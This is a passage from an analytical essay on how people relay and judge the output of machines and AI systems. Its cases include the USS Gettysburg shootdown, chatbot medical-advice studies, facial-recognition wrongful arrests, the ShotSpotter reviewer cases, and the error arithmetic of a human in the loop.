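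Results from hospitals are less encouraging. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught trainee anaesthetists a "two-challenge rule", under which someone whose concern goes unanswered raises it again. The trainees then challenged senior doctors more effectively in a simulator, but the study had no control group, so practice alone may explain some of the gain. Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with practising anaesthetists and found that a workshop on speaking up made no clear difference to whether they spoke up, though one workshop may be too little to undo years of habit.

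Such training also helps only when somebody has noticed the error. It would have helped the two operators on the Sides, but not a man on the Vincennes who had never looked at the altitude. The remedy in his case is a second check. Hospitals have studied second checks for decades because many of them require two nurses to check a dangerous drug.

If two nurses check separately and each misses one error in ten, only one error in a hundred will get past both. But if the first nurse says "this is 5 milligrams, can you check?" and the second glances at the syringe and nods, the pair may miss nearly as many errors as one nurse alone.

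Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses did one for more than nine in ten. But they did only 36 of the checks (1%) independently. Nearly all the rest were "primed", meaning the first nurse had told the second something that could influence the answer. Required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. When nurses chose to do an optional check, the odds of an error were 29% lower, but nurses who choose to check may also be more careful in other ways.

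A randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues (2018) was more favourable, suggesting that a second checker can help a good deal, at least in a simulated emergency. Of the nurses working under a single-check rule, 9% noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, against 33% of those who double-checked. For a wrong vial, it was 54% against 100%. But the trial compared one checker with two, so it can't show whether independent checks work better than primed ones, and the 36 independent checks in Westbrook's hospital are too few to settle that question. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. The case for independent checks still rests mostly on the arithmetic and on experiments like Asch's.

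### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the second passed close behind another jet. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, which had attacked the ships that night after American air strikes.

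The cruiser was there to coordinate the group's air defence and, like the Vincennes, carried the Aegis system, but this time the displays were part of the problem. Friendly aircraft identify themselves to a ship mainly through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), the transponder system that gave the Vincennes its stray military code, and through Link 16, a data network. Both had been failing for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of IFF faults, including out-of-date returns and replies the system failed to match with other tracking data. The table combines those two accounts with The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

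| | What went wrong with the equipment | What people did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Failed intermittently; was not working at the time | The team on duty did not know |
| Link 16 | Down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m.; degraded for weeks | The crew believed it was working properly |
| Radar | A radar plane overhead had a fault | The ship cut its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land |
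| Returning jets | Appeared as "unknown" | The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed |

The operators had just changed shifts, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new team did not know about the IFF fault. The fault changed what a missing reply meant. Suppose that 49 out of 50 friendly jets answer a working IFF system, and that missiles never do. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. When the system is broken, friendly jets don't answer either, so silence can't help distinguish them from missiles. The operators could have read every symbol correctly and still badly misjudged the significance of the missing reply.

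Adding witnesses would not have helped much in this case. Everyone in the room was looking at tracks from the same faulty system and believed it worked, so their errors were correlated before anyone spoke. An independent check would have needed a different source of information as well as a different person.

Still, "unknown" was a fair description of what the system could determine. The screens did not label the jets as missiles. People made that identification, though the investigators found that "multiple data points" should have led them to a different conclusion. If somebody told the captain "missile" while looking at a symbol marked "unknown", that was a serious misreport. But the investigators publicly stated only that the team *believed* the jets were missiles, and the Navy blacked out much of the report before releasing it. The team may have misinterpreted the data and then sincerely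 reported what they believed.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup", the Navy's term for juniors pressing a concern until a senior deals with it. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, although it also lists several such failures. The investigation itself counted the faulty IFF and Link 16 among its reasons for finding the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", because he could have understood the faults and allowed for them. (TWZ quotes "responsible" instead of "reasonable".) An officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis.

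Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the crew failed to voice concerns and relied too much on the ship's technology. These are different faults, because someone who trusts the screen has no concern to voice. Training him to speak up would do little, and telling the new shift that the IFF was unreliable might have done more.

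Warnings did come from outside the room, but late. At 11.25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the mark of friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the group's watch took almost five minutes to order a hold on fire, and the cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear other calls to cease fire. The investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. That would have been hard, since the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, but it was also tracking a third friendly jet.

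## How the public and the police pass on AI output

Unlike the sailors on the Gettysburg, who had at least trained to read their displays, most people who ask a chatbot about a headache have no training in medicine or in using chatbots. They have to decide for themselves what to take from the answer.

### From the chatbot to the user's answer

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having one of ten medical problems, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to consult a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own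 knowledge. For each problem, doctors had already agreed on the right course of action and listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between model and user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
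| User's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the figure fell from 94.9% to about 69% when real people described the symptoms. People misreporting a display can't have caused this drop, because it happened before the chatbot had displayed its advice. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message left out necessary information, though seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The chatbots also made mistakes, including two answers that focused on a single minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia".

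The fall from about 69% to under 34.5% looks more like misreporting, because users left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had displayed. But they were giving their own opinion and had not been asked to report what the chatbot displayed. They also had good reason to be selective, since the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of those were correct.

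A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, so someone who picked that many of the chatbot's suggestions by drawing lots would keep any given one about 60% of the time (1.33 / 2.21). If 69% of conversations contained one correct condition each, it would survive into the final answer in:

0.60 × 69% ≈ 41%

Picking at random would therefore explain most of the fall. Some users may have forgotten or misread a suggestion, and others may have considered and rejected it, but the final answers don't show which. An experiment on misreporting would have to ask people what the chatbot had told them and compare their answers with the transcript.

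The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which people got right about 43% of the time. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both tasks, which is true but leaves out that they did worse at naming conditions.

Bean and colleagues collected their data on three models between August and October 2024. Rebecca Payne, a family doctor on the team, concluded that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician", as quoted in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. The study can't show that this is true of the models people use now, which are much stronger.

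Several tests of newer models leave out the lay user. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.2 to run a triage tool, play the patient and judge the results, although people also rated some of the output. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tests how chatbots, including GPT-5.4, judge urgency from a single message. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that test design accounts for part of the apparent failure, but its tests had no human participants.

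Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with LLMs, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users had. They also had difficulty with different scenarios than real users did.

Stronger models could help real users in at least two ways, though neither would make people better at repeating what they read. A chatbot that asks better questions would get people to mention some of the symptoms they leave out. And if nine in ten of its suggestions were correct instead of one in three, users could choose carelessly and still usually be right.

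### Long, hedged and different each time

A heart rate has two or three digits, so it is easy to tell whether a nurse repeated it correctly. Suppose Mrs Hale's daughter asks a chatbot about her mother's racing heart and gets a 300-word answer: dehydration is the most likely cause, atrial fibrillation is possible, and she should call an ambulance if her mother faints or has chest pain. She tells her brother, "It said she's probably dehydrated." That is a fair paraphrase of one part of the answer, but he doesn't learn when to call an ambulance. It is hard to say how bad her report is, because any one-sentence version has to leave out most of the answer.

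People can leave out some hedges without losing much. If a chatbot ends every medical answer with advice to see a doctor, that line is as likely to follow a right answer as a wrong one, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the answer is right. The word "possible" before "atrial fibrillation" is worth keeping if the chatbot uses it only when the evidence is thin. But both look like routine caution, and a reader who has learned to skip one may skip the other.

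The voice-message experiment by Graeber and colleagues suggests that people easily drop hedges when retelling a message, but its speakers were relaying short recordings. Someone relaying a chatbot's answer can reread it, which should help, but has much more text to cut, so they could drop more or fewer hedges than those speakers did.

People who pass on a chatbot's answer may also misreport how certain it was. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Fluent prose can sound confident even when the evidence behind it is weak, so a person who reports that impression as the chatbot's level of certainty may be describing only its style.

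Chatbots also vary in a way that most instruments don't. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. This makes it hard to check a report by asking the chatbot again. If a chatbot recommends an ambulance in 90% of runs and rest in the other 10%, two runs will disagree 18% of the time:

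2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If a brother asks a chatbot the same question his sister asked and gets a different answer, she may still have reported hers faithfully. Chatbot answers are easier to keep than most sensor readings, because she can probably scroll up and forward the whole conversation.

### What a face search returns

Police officers who search for a face get a shorter answer than a chatbot user does, but they can still leave out its uncertainty when they report it. The software turns the face in a photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar that list is to the one for each face in a database. It then returns the closest faces in order, often with a similarity score for each. The score only ranks a face against the others, on a scale that the software's maker chose, so 92 out of 100 doesn't mean a 92% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

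Unless someone sets a minimum score, the search returns a closest face even when the culprit isn't in the database. And in a large database, a few strangers may look very similar. The system that police use in St. Louis holds more than 250,000 mugshots. Suppose that one innocent face in 100,000 is close enough to a blurry image to make the list, which gives 2.5 innocent candidates per search. Suppose also that the culprit is in the database half the time, and that the search then finds him nine times in ten, or 0.45 times per search overall. The share of listed candidates who are the culprit is:

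0.45 / (0.45 + 2.5) ≈ 15%

Apart from the size of the database, these numbers are invented. The face at the top of the list should also be a more likely match than the average one, but nobody could work out the real figure from a similarity score alone. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs. However, an expert told the newspaper that nobody has independently tested it the way police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from the list.

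### How police describe the results

The Post found 23 police departments with records detailed enough to show what officers did after a search. Fifteen had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". According to another, police had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief.

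The officers in these cases may have overstated how certain the match was, or they may have accurately copied a displayed score of 100 and misled only readers who took it for a probability. Nobody can tell without the original search results, and police don't always keep those. An arrest made without independent evidence may still be of the right person. The Post found four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky, and one of the suspects had pleaded guilty.

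Christopher Gatlin's case shows how a weak result can turn into firm evidence. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. Months later, a detective ran a facial recognition search on a still from a blurry video, in which a hood and surgical mask hid much of one attacker's face. The software returned several people, including Gatlin. The city's policy described such results as "nonscientific" and warned officers not to base any decision on them alone.

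Detectives then showed the guard photographs of six men. He had a brain injury from the attack and told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph aside and pointed to someone else. A detective kept asking questions and encouraged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap, and the guard switched to Gatlin. In their complaint, the police wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified" in an assault caught on video, without stating who or what had identified him.

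The detective steered the guard, so the guard's choice wasn't independent confirmation of the software's match, though it might look that way to anyone who read the file. Even a properly run line-up would have had a weaker form of this problem, because the software and a witness can make the same mistake for the same reason. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Post that the software may pick someone who looks so much like the culprit that a witness will naturally choose him too.

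Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024 after watching a video of the line-up, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. The lead detective answered "I do not" when asked in court whether this was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

Specialists can also reduce a long list to one name. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested over stolen watches, Michigan's software returned hundreds of possible matches. A trained image examiner chose his photograph and later explained under oath how well the lips, cheeks and facial hair matched. She seems to have read the screen correctly but misjudged the resemblance. The detectives could have judged the strength of the lead much better from "one of several hundred possible matches" than from his name.

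A wrongful arrest can also follow a correct match. In 2024 Miami police arrested Jason Vernau for cashing a fraudulent cheque after the software correctly identified him in a bank's video. He had been cashing a legitimate cheque that day, and the error happened before the search, when the bank's investigator sent police the wrong clip.

The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists at least fourteen, and more lawsuits have followed:

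- ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) covers a Florida man's suit against several agencies.
- TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that a woman whom US marshals arrested at gunpoint in Tennessee is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.
- Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, describes a suit over a false match that also raises questions about police reliance on private security systems.

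None of these lawsuits is by itself evidence that an officer misreported a search result, because an officer can write "possible match, needs checking" and still arrest the person. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that many defendants never learn that police ran a search, so the known cases can't show how common misreporting is either.

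In November 2026 a federal judge let a suit go ahead against a detective in Florence, Kentucky, where the Post had found four uncorroborated arrests. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he wasn't at the bank at the time. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. Even this wording overstates what the software does, since a face search compares faces and can't conclude that anyone committed a crime.

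### Gunshots that a person reclassified

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, is designed so that a person reviews its output before the police receive it. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) describes three steps. Microphones on lamp posts, usually 15 to 20 per square mile, record a bang. An algorithm classifies the sound as gunfire or not and locates its source by comparing when it reached each microphone. Then a human reviewer listens to the recording and can overrule the algorithm. The whole process takes less than a minute.

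The company said in 2021 that the reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time. Associated Press' *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* (2023) reports this figure and describes a 19-page manual for reviewers. The manual tells them to consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire and whether its waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree".

A ShotSpotter reviewer who changes "firework" to "gunshot" isn't necessarily misreporting, because the recording is also part of the display and the company openly presents the alert as a human judgement. In its 2021 reply to an earlier Associated Press story, SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, stressed that people, not algorithms, publish the alerts. A police officer or prosecutor would be misreporting if they told a court that "the algorithm" detected a gunshot when it had labelled the sound a firework.

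The manual also shows how an organisation can remove uncertainty by policy. New York's police department asked ShotSpotter to send alerts only for definite classifications, not for "probable gunfire". According to the manual, this "trains the reviewer to be decisive".

Suppose a reviewer hears 100 suspicious bangs. She is 95% sure that each of 80 is gunfire and 60% sure about each of the other 20, and her confidence is accurate. If she can label those 20 "probable", police know that about 76 of the first group and 12 of the second are real. If she has to call all 100 gunfire, about 88 of the alerts are real, but officers can't tell which 20 deserve more doubt. If she dismisses those 20 instead, about 12 real shootings go unreported.

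Police have sometimes supplied the classification themselves. The Associated Press's *How AI-Powered Tech Landed Man in Jail with Scant Evidence* (2021) reports that a ShotSpotter engineer testified in a 2016 trial in Rochester, New York, that an employee had reclassified a sound from a helicopter to a bullet because police told them to. If those officers later cited the alert to support their account, it would not have been independent evidence, because the classification came from them.

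In most cases nobody knows whether the algorithm or the reviewer was right. The company claims 97% accuracy overall and says that an analytics firm it commissioned verified the figure. Max, who works for a public defender's office, cites data in which officers found no evidence of gunfire after 89% of alerts. But officers can miss a bullet casing, and revolvers don't eject casings when fired, so finding nothing doesn't prove that nobody fired. Neither figure separates out the alerts in which the reviewer overruled the algorithm, so neither shows whether the reviewers help.

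### The case of Michael Williams

On the night of 31 May 2020, someone shot Safarian Herring, aged 25, in Michael Williams's car in Chicago. Williams drove him to hospital, where Herring later died. Williams told police that the shot came from another car. They arrested Williams for murder three months later, and he spent about 11 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence.

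The table traces the ShotSpotter evidence from the algorithm to the court. The last three rows come from the MacArthur Justice Center's *Amended Civil Rights Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed on Williams's behalf. They give his side's account, though the complaint quotes the documents directly.

| Source | What was the sound? | Where did it come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A firework, with 98% confidence | Near East 63rd Street and South Stony Island Avenue |
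| Reviewer, within a minute | A gunshot | The same place |
| ShotSpotter report given to police | A gunshot | An "approximate" point, with an 82-foot margin of error |
| Detective's report | A gunshot | An "exact location" in the northbound lane |
| Police statement to the judge | A gunshot | Inside Williams's car |

(The complaint puts the algorithm's confidence at "almost 99%", which may be the same number rounded differently.)

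The clearest misreport came from the detective, who wrote in his report that the technology had "pinpointed the gunshot's exact location". But the ShotSpotter report warned that its locations were approximate, that investigators should corroborate them, and that a shot in an enclosed space might affect detection. A traffic lane is about 12 feet wide, so a margin of 82 feet covers nearly seven lanes in each direction. With that margin, ShotSpotter couldn't distinguish a shot inside Williams's car from one fired in the next lane.

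Prosecutors also relied on a video that they said showed another car nearby with its windows up, which would rule out a shot from that car's passenger window. But the complaint cites a medical examiner who found no sign of close-range firing and a laboratory that found no gunshot residue on the passenger's headrest.

SoundThinking (2026) replies that its system identifies gunfire, not people, and that the arrest report never mentioned ShotSpotter. According to the complaint, the arrest report gave no specific evidence, only the claim that Williams's statements contradicted the investigation. A prosecutor later confirmed in court that the grand jury had heard ShotSpotter evidence.

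The company also says it told prosecutors that the system isn't designed to detect shots inside a closed vehicle. In 2021 it believed that its forensic report "may have contributed" to Williams's release, but by 2026 it believed that it "was responsible" for his release because it had contacted the prosecutors. Williams's lawyers had also asked the court to exclude the ShotSpotter evidence, and prosecutors withdrew it before a hearing on its reliability. The company's contact with prosecutors, the lawyers' challenge, or both could have led to his release.

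Journalists then misreported the same alert. It listed a street address about a mile from the intersection, although its map and coordinates pointed to the intersection. When a later report changed the address, Vice wrote that ShotSpotter had moved the alert's coordinates to where Williams's car had been. The location on the map had stayed the same, as the Associated Press clarified in a note quoted in the company's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022). The mismatch between the alert's address and its coordinates contributed to the error. A court dismissed the company's defamation suit against Vice, but Vice added a correction, according to ShotSpotter.

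It is still unknown whether the algorithm or the reviewer was right about the sound. Williams's lawyers call the reviewer's decision unreliable, but Williams himself says somebody fired into his car, and the complaint points to a dark car beside his at that intersection at about the time of the alert. If that is what happened, the sound was probably a gunshot and the reviewer was right to overrule the algorithm. The shot may instead have come from somewhere else nearby, and the microphones may have picked up a real firework.

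No court has settled the question. In March 2026 Chicago agreed to pay Williams $500,000 to end his lawsuit, without any finding that his claims were valid, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*.

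## When a person between machine and action adds errors or removes them

In Michael Williams's case, a reviewer listened to the recording behind the ShotSpotter alert and decided that the algorithm was wrong. A detective, who only had to copy down the alert's location, turned an approximate point into an exact one. Organisations often give one person both jobs, judging the machine's output and relaying it. A nurse, for example, may have to tell the doctor that Mrs Hale's monitor shows 118 and also decide whether he believes the reading himself.

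A "human in the loop", meaning someone who must approve a machine's output or can stop it, often relays the output too, and so can introduce an error into a correct one. People who want a human in the loop are usually thinking of the person's role in judging the output, not relaying it.

### What a relay cannot add

According to the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, if events in the world affect a person's report only through the display, the report can't contain more information about the world than the display did. A careless person loses some of the information that a perfect relay would preserve.

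If a yes-or-no alarm is wrong 2% of the time, 200 out of 10,000 outputs are wrong. A person who sees only the alarm and accidentally reverses 3% of its outputs when relaying them would correct 6 of those errors but make 294 of the 9,800 correct outputs wrong. The listener would get 488 wrong reports instead of 200.

The theorem is about information, and a person can be useful without adding any. A cardiologist who explains a heart tracing to Mrs Hale's daughter may add nothing to what the tracing contains, but the daughter couldn't have read it herself.

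A judge can do better than the display if he has evidence from another source, as the nurse does when she feels Mrs Hale's pulse. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a model that predicts as well as possible from its data. A person can beat such a model only by using information it lacks, as a doctor might after treating the same patient for years.

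Real software falls short of that ideal, so people can sometimes catch its mistakes by examining the same evidence more closely. The ShotSpotter reviewer could hear the whole recording, which the label "firework" summarized in one word.

### Catching errors and making new ones

Whether a judge helps depends on three numbers. Let m be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the person catches and puts right, and r the share of correct outputs that the person distorts. The error rate with the person inserted is:

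m(1 − c) + (1 − m)r

The first term is the machine errors that get past him, and the second is the new errors he makes. Suppose the machine is wrong 2% of the time, and the person catches half of its errors but distorts 3% of its correct outputs:

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0394

The person corrects half of the machine's errors, but the error rate still rises from 2% to 3.9%. In 10,000 outputs, he corrects 100 wrong ones and misreports 294 correct ones. To break even, he could misreport no more than mc / (1 − m) of the correct outputs, where m is the machine's error rate and c is the share of its errors that he corrects. Here, that limit is about 1%.

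To remove as many errors as he adds, he has to be 49 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one, because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. The judge in this example is only about 17 times as likely. The relay with the alarm changed both kinds at the same rate, so he could not break even.

The same person can be a great help with a poor machine and a liability with a good one:

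| Machine's error rate | Error rate with the person (c = 50%, r = 3%) | Highest r at which he does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.1% | 21% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.05% |

The distortions counted in r include both slips in relaying an output and mistaken judgements about it. At the Melbourne hospital, nurses who only had to copy glucose readings got 13% of the values wrong, though many of those errors were too small to matter. Someone who distorted 13% of a good machine's outputs in ways that did matter would add more errors than they removed, even if they caught every machine error. If the listener receives the reading directly and the person only adds a comment, the listener still gets the person's judgement without the relaying slips.

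Of the three numbers, m is the easiest to find, because makers test their machines, though often in easier conditions than those in real use. Researchers can measure c by planting errors. Hardly anyone measures r outside an experiment, because that means going back to correct outputs and checking what people did to them.

How often people overrule a machine doesn't show whether they add more errors than they remove. ShotSpotter's reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time. If the algorithm was wrong on 2% of sounds, at least eight in ten of those disagreements were mistakes. If it was wrong on 20% and the reviewers caught half of its errors, every disagreement could have been a correction.

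One experiment comes close to giving both c and r. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), accuracy was roughly 80% normally and fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong, with a smaller drop for experienced radiologists. If the 80% applies to cases with correct suggestions, r is about 20% and c is at most 45%. Even the best of these radiologists would then improve only on software that was wrong at least 31% of the time. That estimate is probably too harsh on them, because they were choosing a grade on a scale, and being one grade out may not harm a patient.

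The value of c can also change over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an AI system weakens the abilities that supervision requires. People who have to approve one step after another stop reading what they approve, and people who no longer do the work themselves forget how to spot mistakes in it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial automation in 1983. It is unclear how fast this happens with current AI systems, because some of the evidence is people's own accounts of losing interest. Still, a value of c measured in someone's first week may be too high for their second year.

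Better machines may also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

The formula weights all errors equally, but shooting down an airliner (a false action) is a different mistake from holding fire while a missile approaches (false restraint).

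Suppose a person can only veto a machine's recommendations to fire. With the same numbers as before, in 10,000 recommendations he prevents 100 false actions and causes 294 false restraints. He makes more mistakes than he prevents, but he is still worth having if a false action is more than about three times as bad as a false restraint.

This is the best arithmetical case for a human veto, but it doesn't apply to someone who can also make action more likely. On the Vincennes, the false reports of an F-14 in a dive made firing more likely.

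Failing to act can also do harm. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes how a timing error in 1991 kept an American Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which then killed 28 soldiers in their barracks. Engineers can't measure how many mistaken failures to act are as bad as one mistaken action, so someone has to decide, preferably before an emergency.

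### Experiments on people working with AI

Most experiments in this area compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI, without separating c from r. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

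| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

One set of experiments in the sample shows the pattern well because the software got 73% of answers right on each of two tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the software. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the software, which was less than the software got alone.

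The software was wrong 27% of the time on both tasks, so the formula gives minimums for how many errors people corrected and how many correct answers they spoiled. They must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors on the bird task, a c of 63% or more, and spoiled at least 4 of every 73 correct answers on the review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine, which would explain both results.

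In more than 95% of the systems in these experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Like the chatbot users in Bean and colleagues' study, participants gave their own answers, and nobody asked them what the AI had displayed. They may have made some answers worse because they misread the output, but the results can't show how many.

The average loss is also less certain than people often suggest. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023.

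Newer evidence agrees with the original, however. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. They calculated 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The loss looks bigger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models are probably older than those people use now.

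In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis it was associated with larger gains over working alone. The 2026 analysis also associated better results with dividing a task so that people and AI did different parts. Neither association shows cause and effect. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a difficulty with dividing the work. To hand the right cases to a person, a system has to predict when the person will do better, and it can't do that reliably if the person's advantage comes from information the system doesn't have.

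*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2024 results to criticize the phrase "human in the loop". It argues that the phrase reassures the public about systems in which nobody has shown that the human helps, much as "greenwashing" reassures people about polluters. That complaint is fair, but the paper goes too far in suggesting from these results that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The loss is measured against the AI alone, so a better AI raises the standard for comparison. In the table of error rates above, the person does more harm as the machine improves, but the total error rate still falls from 17.1% to 3.0%. It could rise if people also became careless, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, but the pooled results don't show that.

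### Two lessons from one shootdown

People have drawn opposite conclusions about autonomous weapons from the Vincennes. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, cites it as one of six reasons to think that robots could one day behave better in war than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he describes scenario fulfillment as a human weakness under stress and writes that robots "need not be vulnerable to such patterns of behavior".

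He writes only that people believe scenario fulfillment partly contributed to the shootdown. He calls his designs very preliminary and lists distinguishing combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems.

The case does help him in one respect. Fogarty thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied on the system's data alone. This part of the argument doesn't depend on what caused the error. If the coordinator confused range with altitude, or someone asked about the wrong track number, a weapon that took altitude straight from the radar would also have avoided that mistake.

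But so would a captain who read the altitude himself. The relay failed in those last seconds, but Arkin's remedy removes the captain's judgment as well. A machine in his place would also have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft. If it had followed the standing orders, it would have assumed this one was hostile and might have fired even with perfect data.

Arkin's first reason is stronger. He argues that a robot can hold fire when in doubt because it doesn't need to protect itself. But that doesn't apply to a missile system meant to protect the people aboard a ship.

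By contrast, *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) traces the error to the Aegis computer, which gave the airliner an icon that made it look like an F-14. In Singer's account, the crew trusted the computer over the "hard data", and none of the 18 people on the command crew would challenge it. He concludes that the humans in the loop had only a veto, which nobody was willing to use.

Much of this doesn't fit the record. The hard data came from the same computer. The large screens showed "F-14" because an operator had typed that label, and one officer did tell the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, which drew on 1988 leaks of Fogarty's findings, was closer to the record when it reported that sailors had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain.

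Still, Singer has a point about the last step, because the senior officers treated the label as established once it was on the screen. The display was showing a colleague's mistake, so the shootdown involved both a distorted output and too much trust in a display. Ding traces the accident to how the Navy and its contractors had designed the system years earlier, rather than to the crew's psychology or their faith in computers.

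### When the machine is wrong

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and eventually reported five. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, recounts that he put the odds at 50/50 and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warnings.

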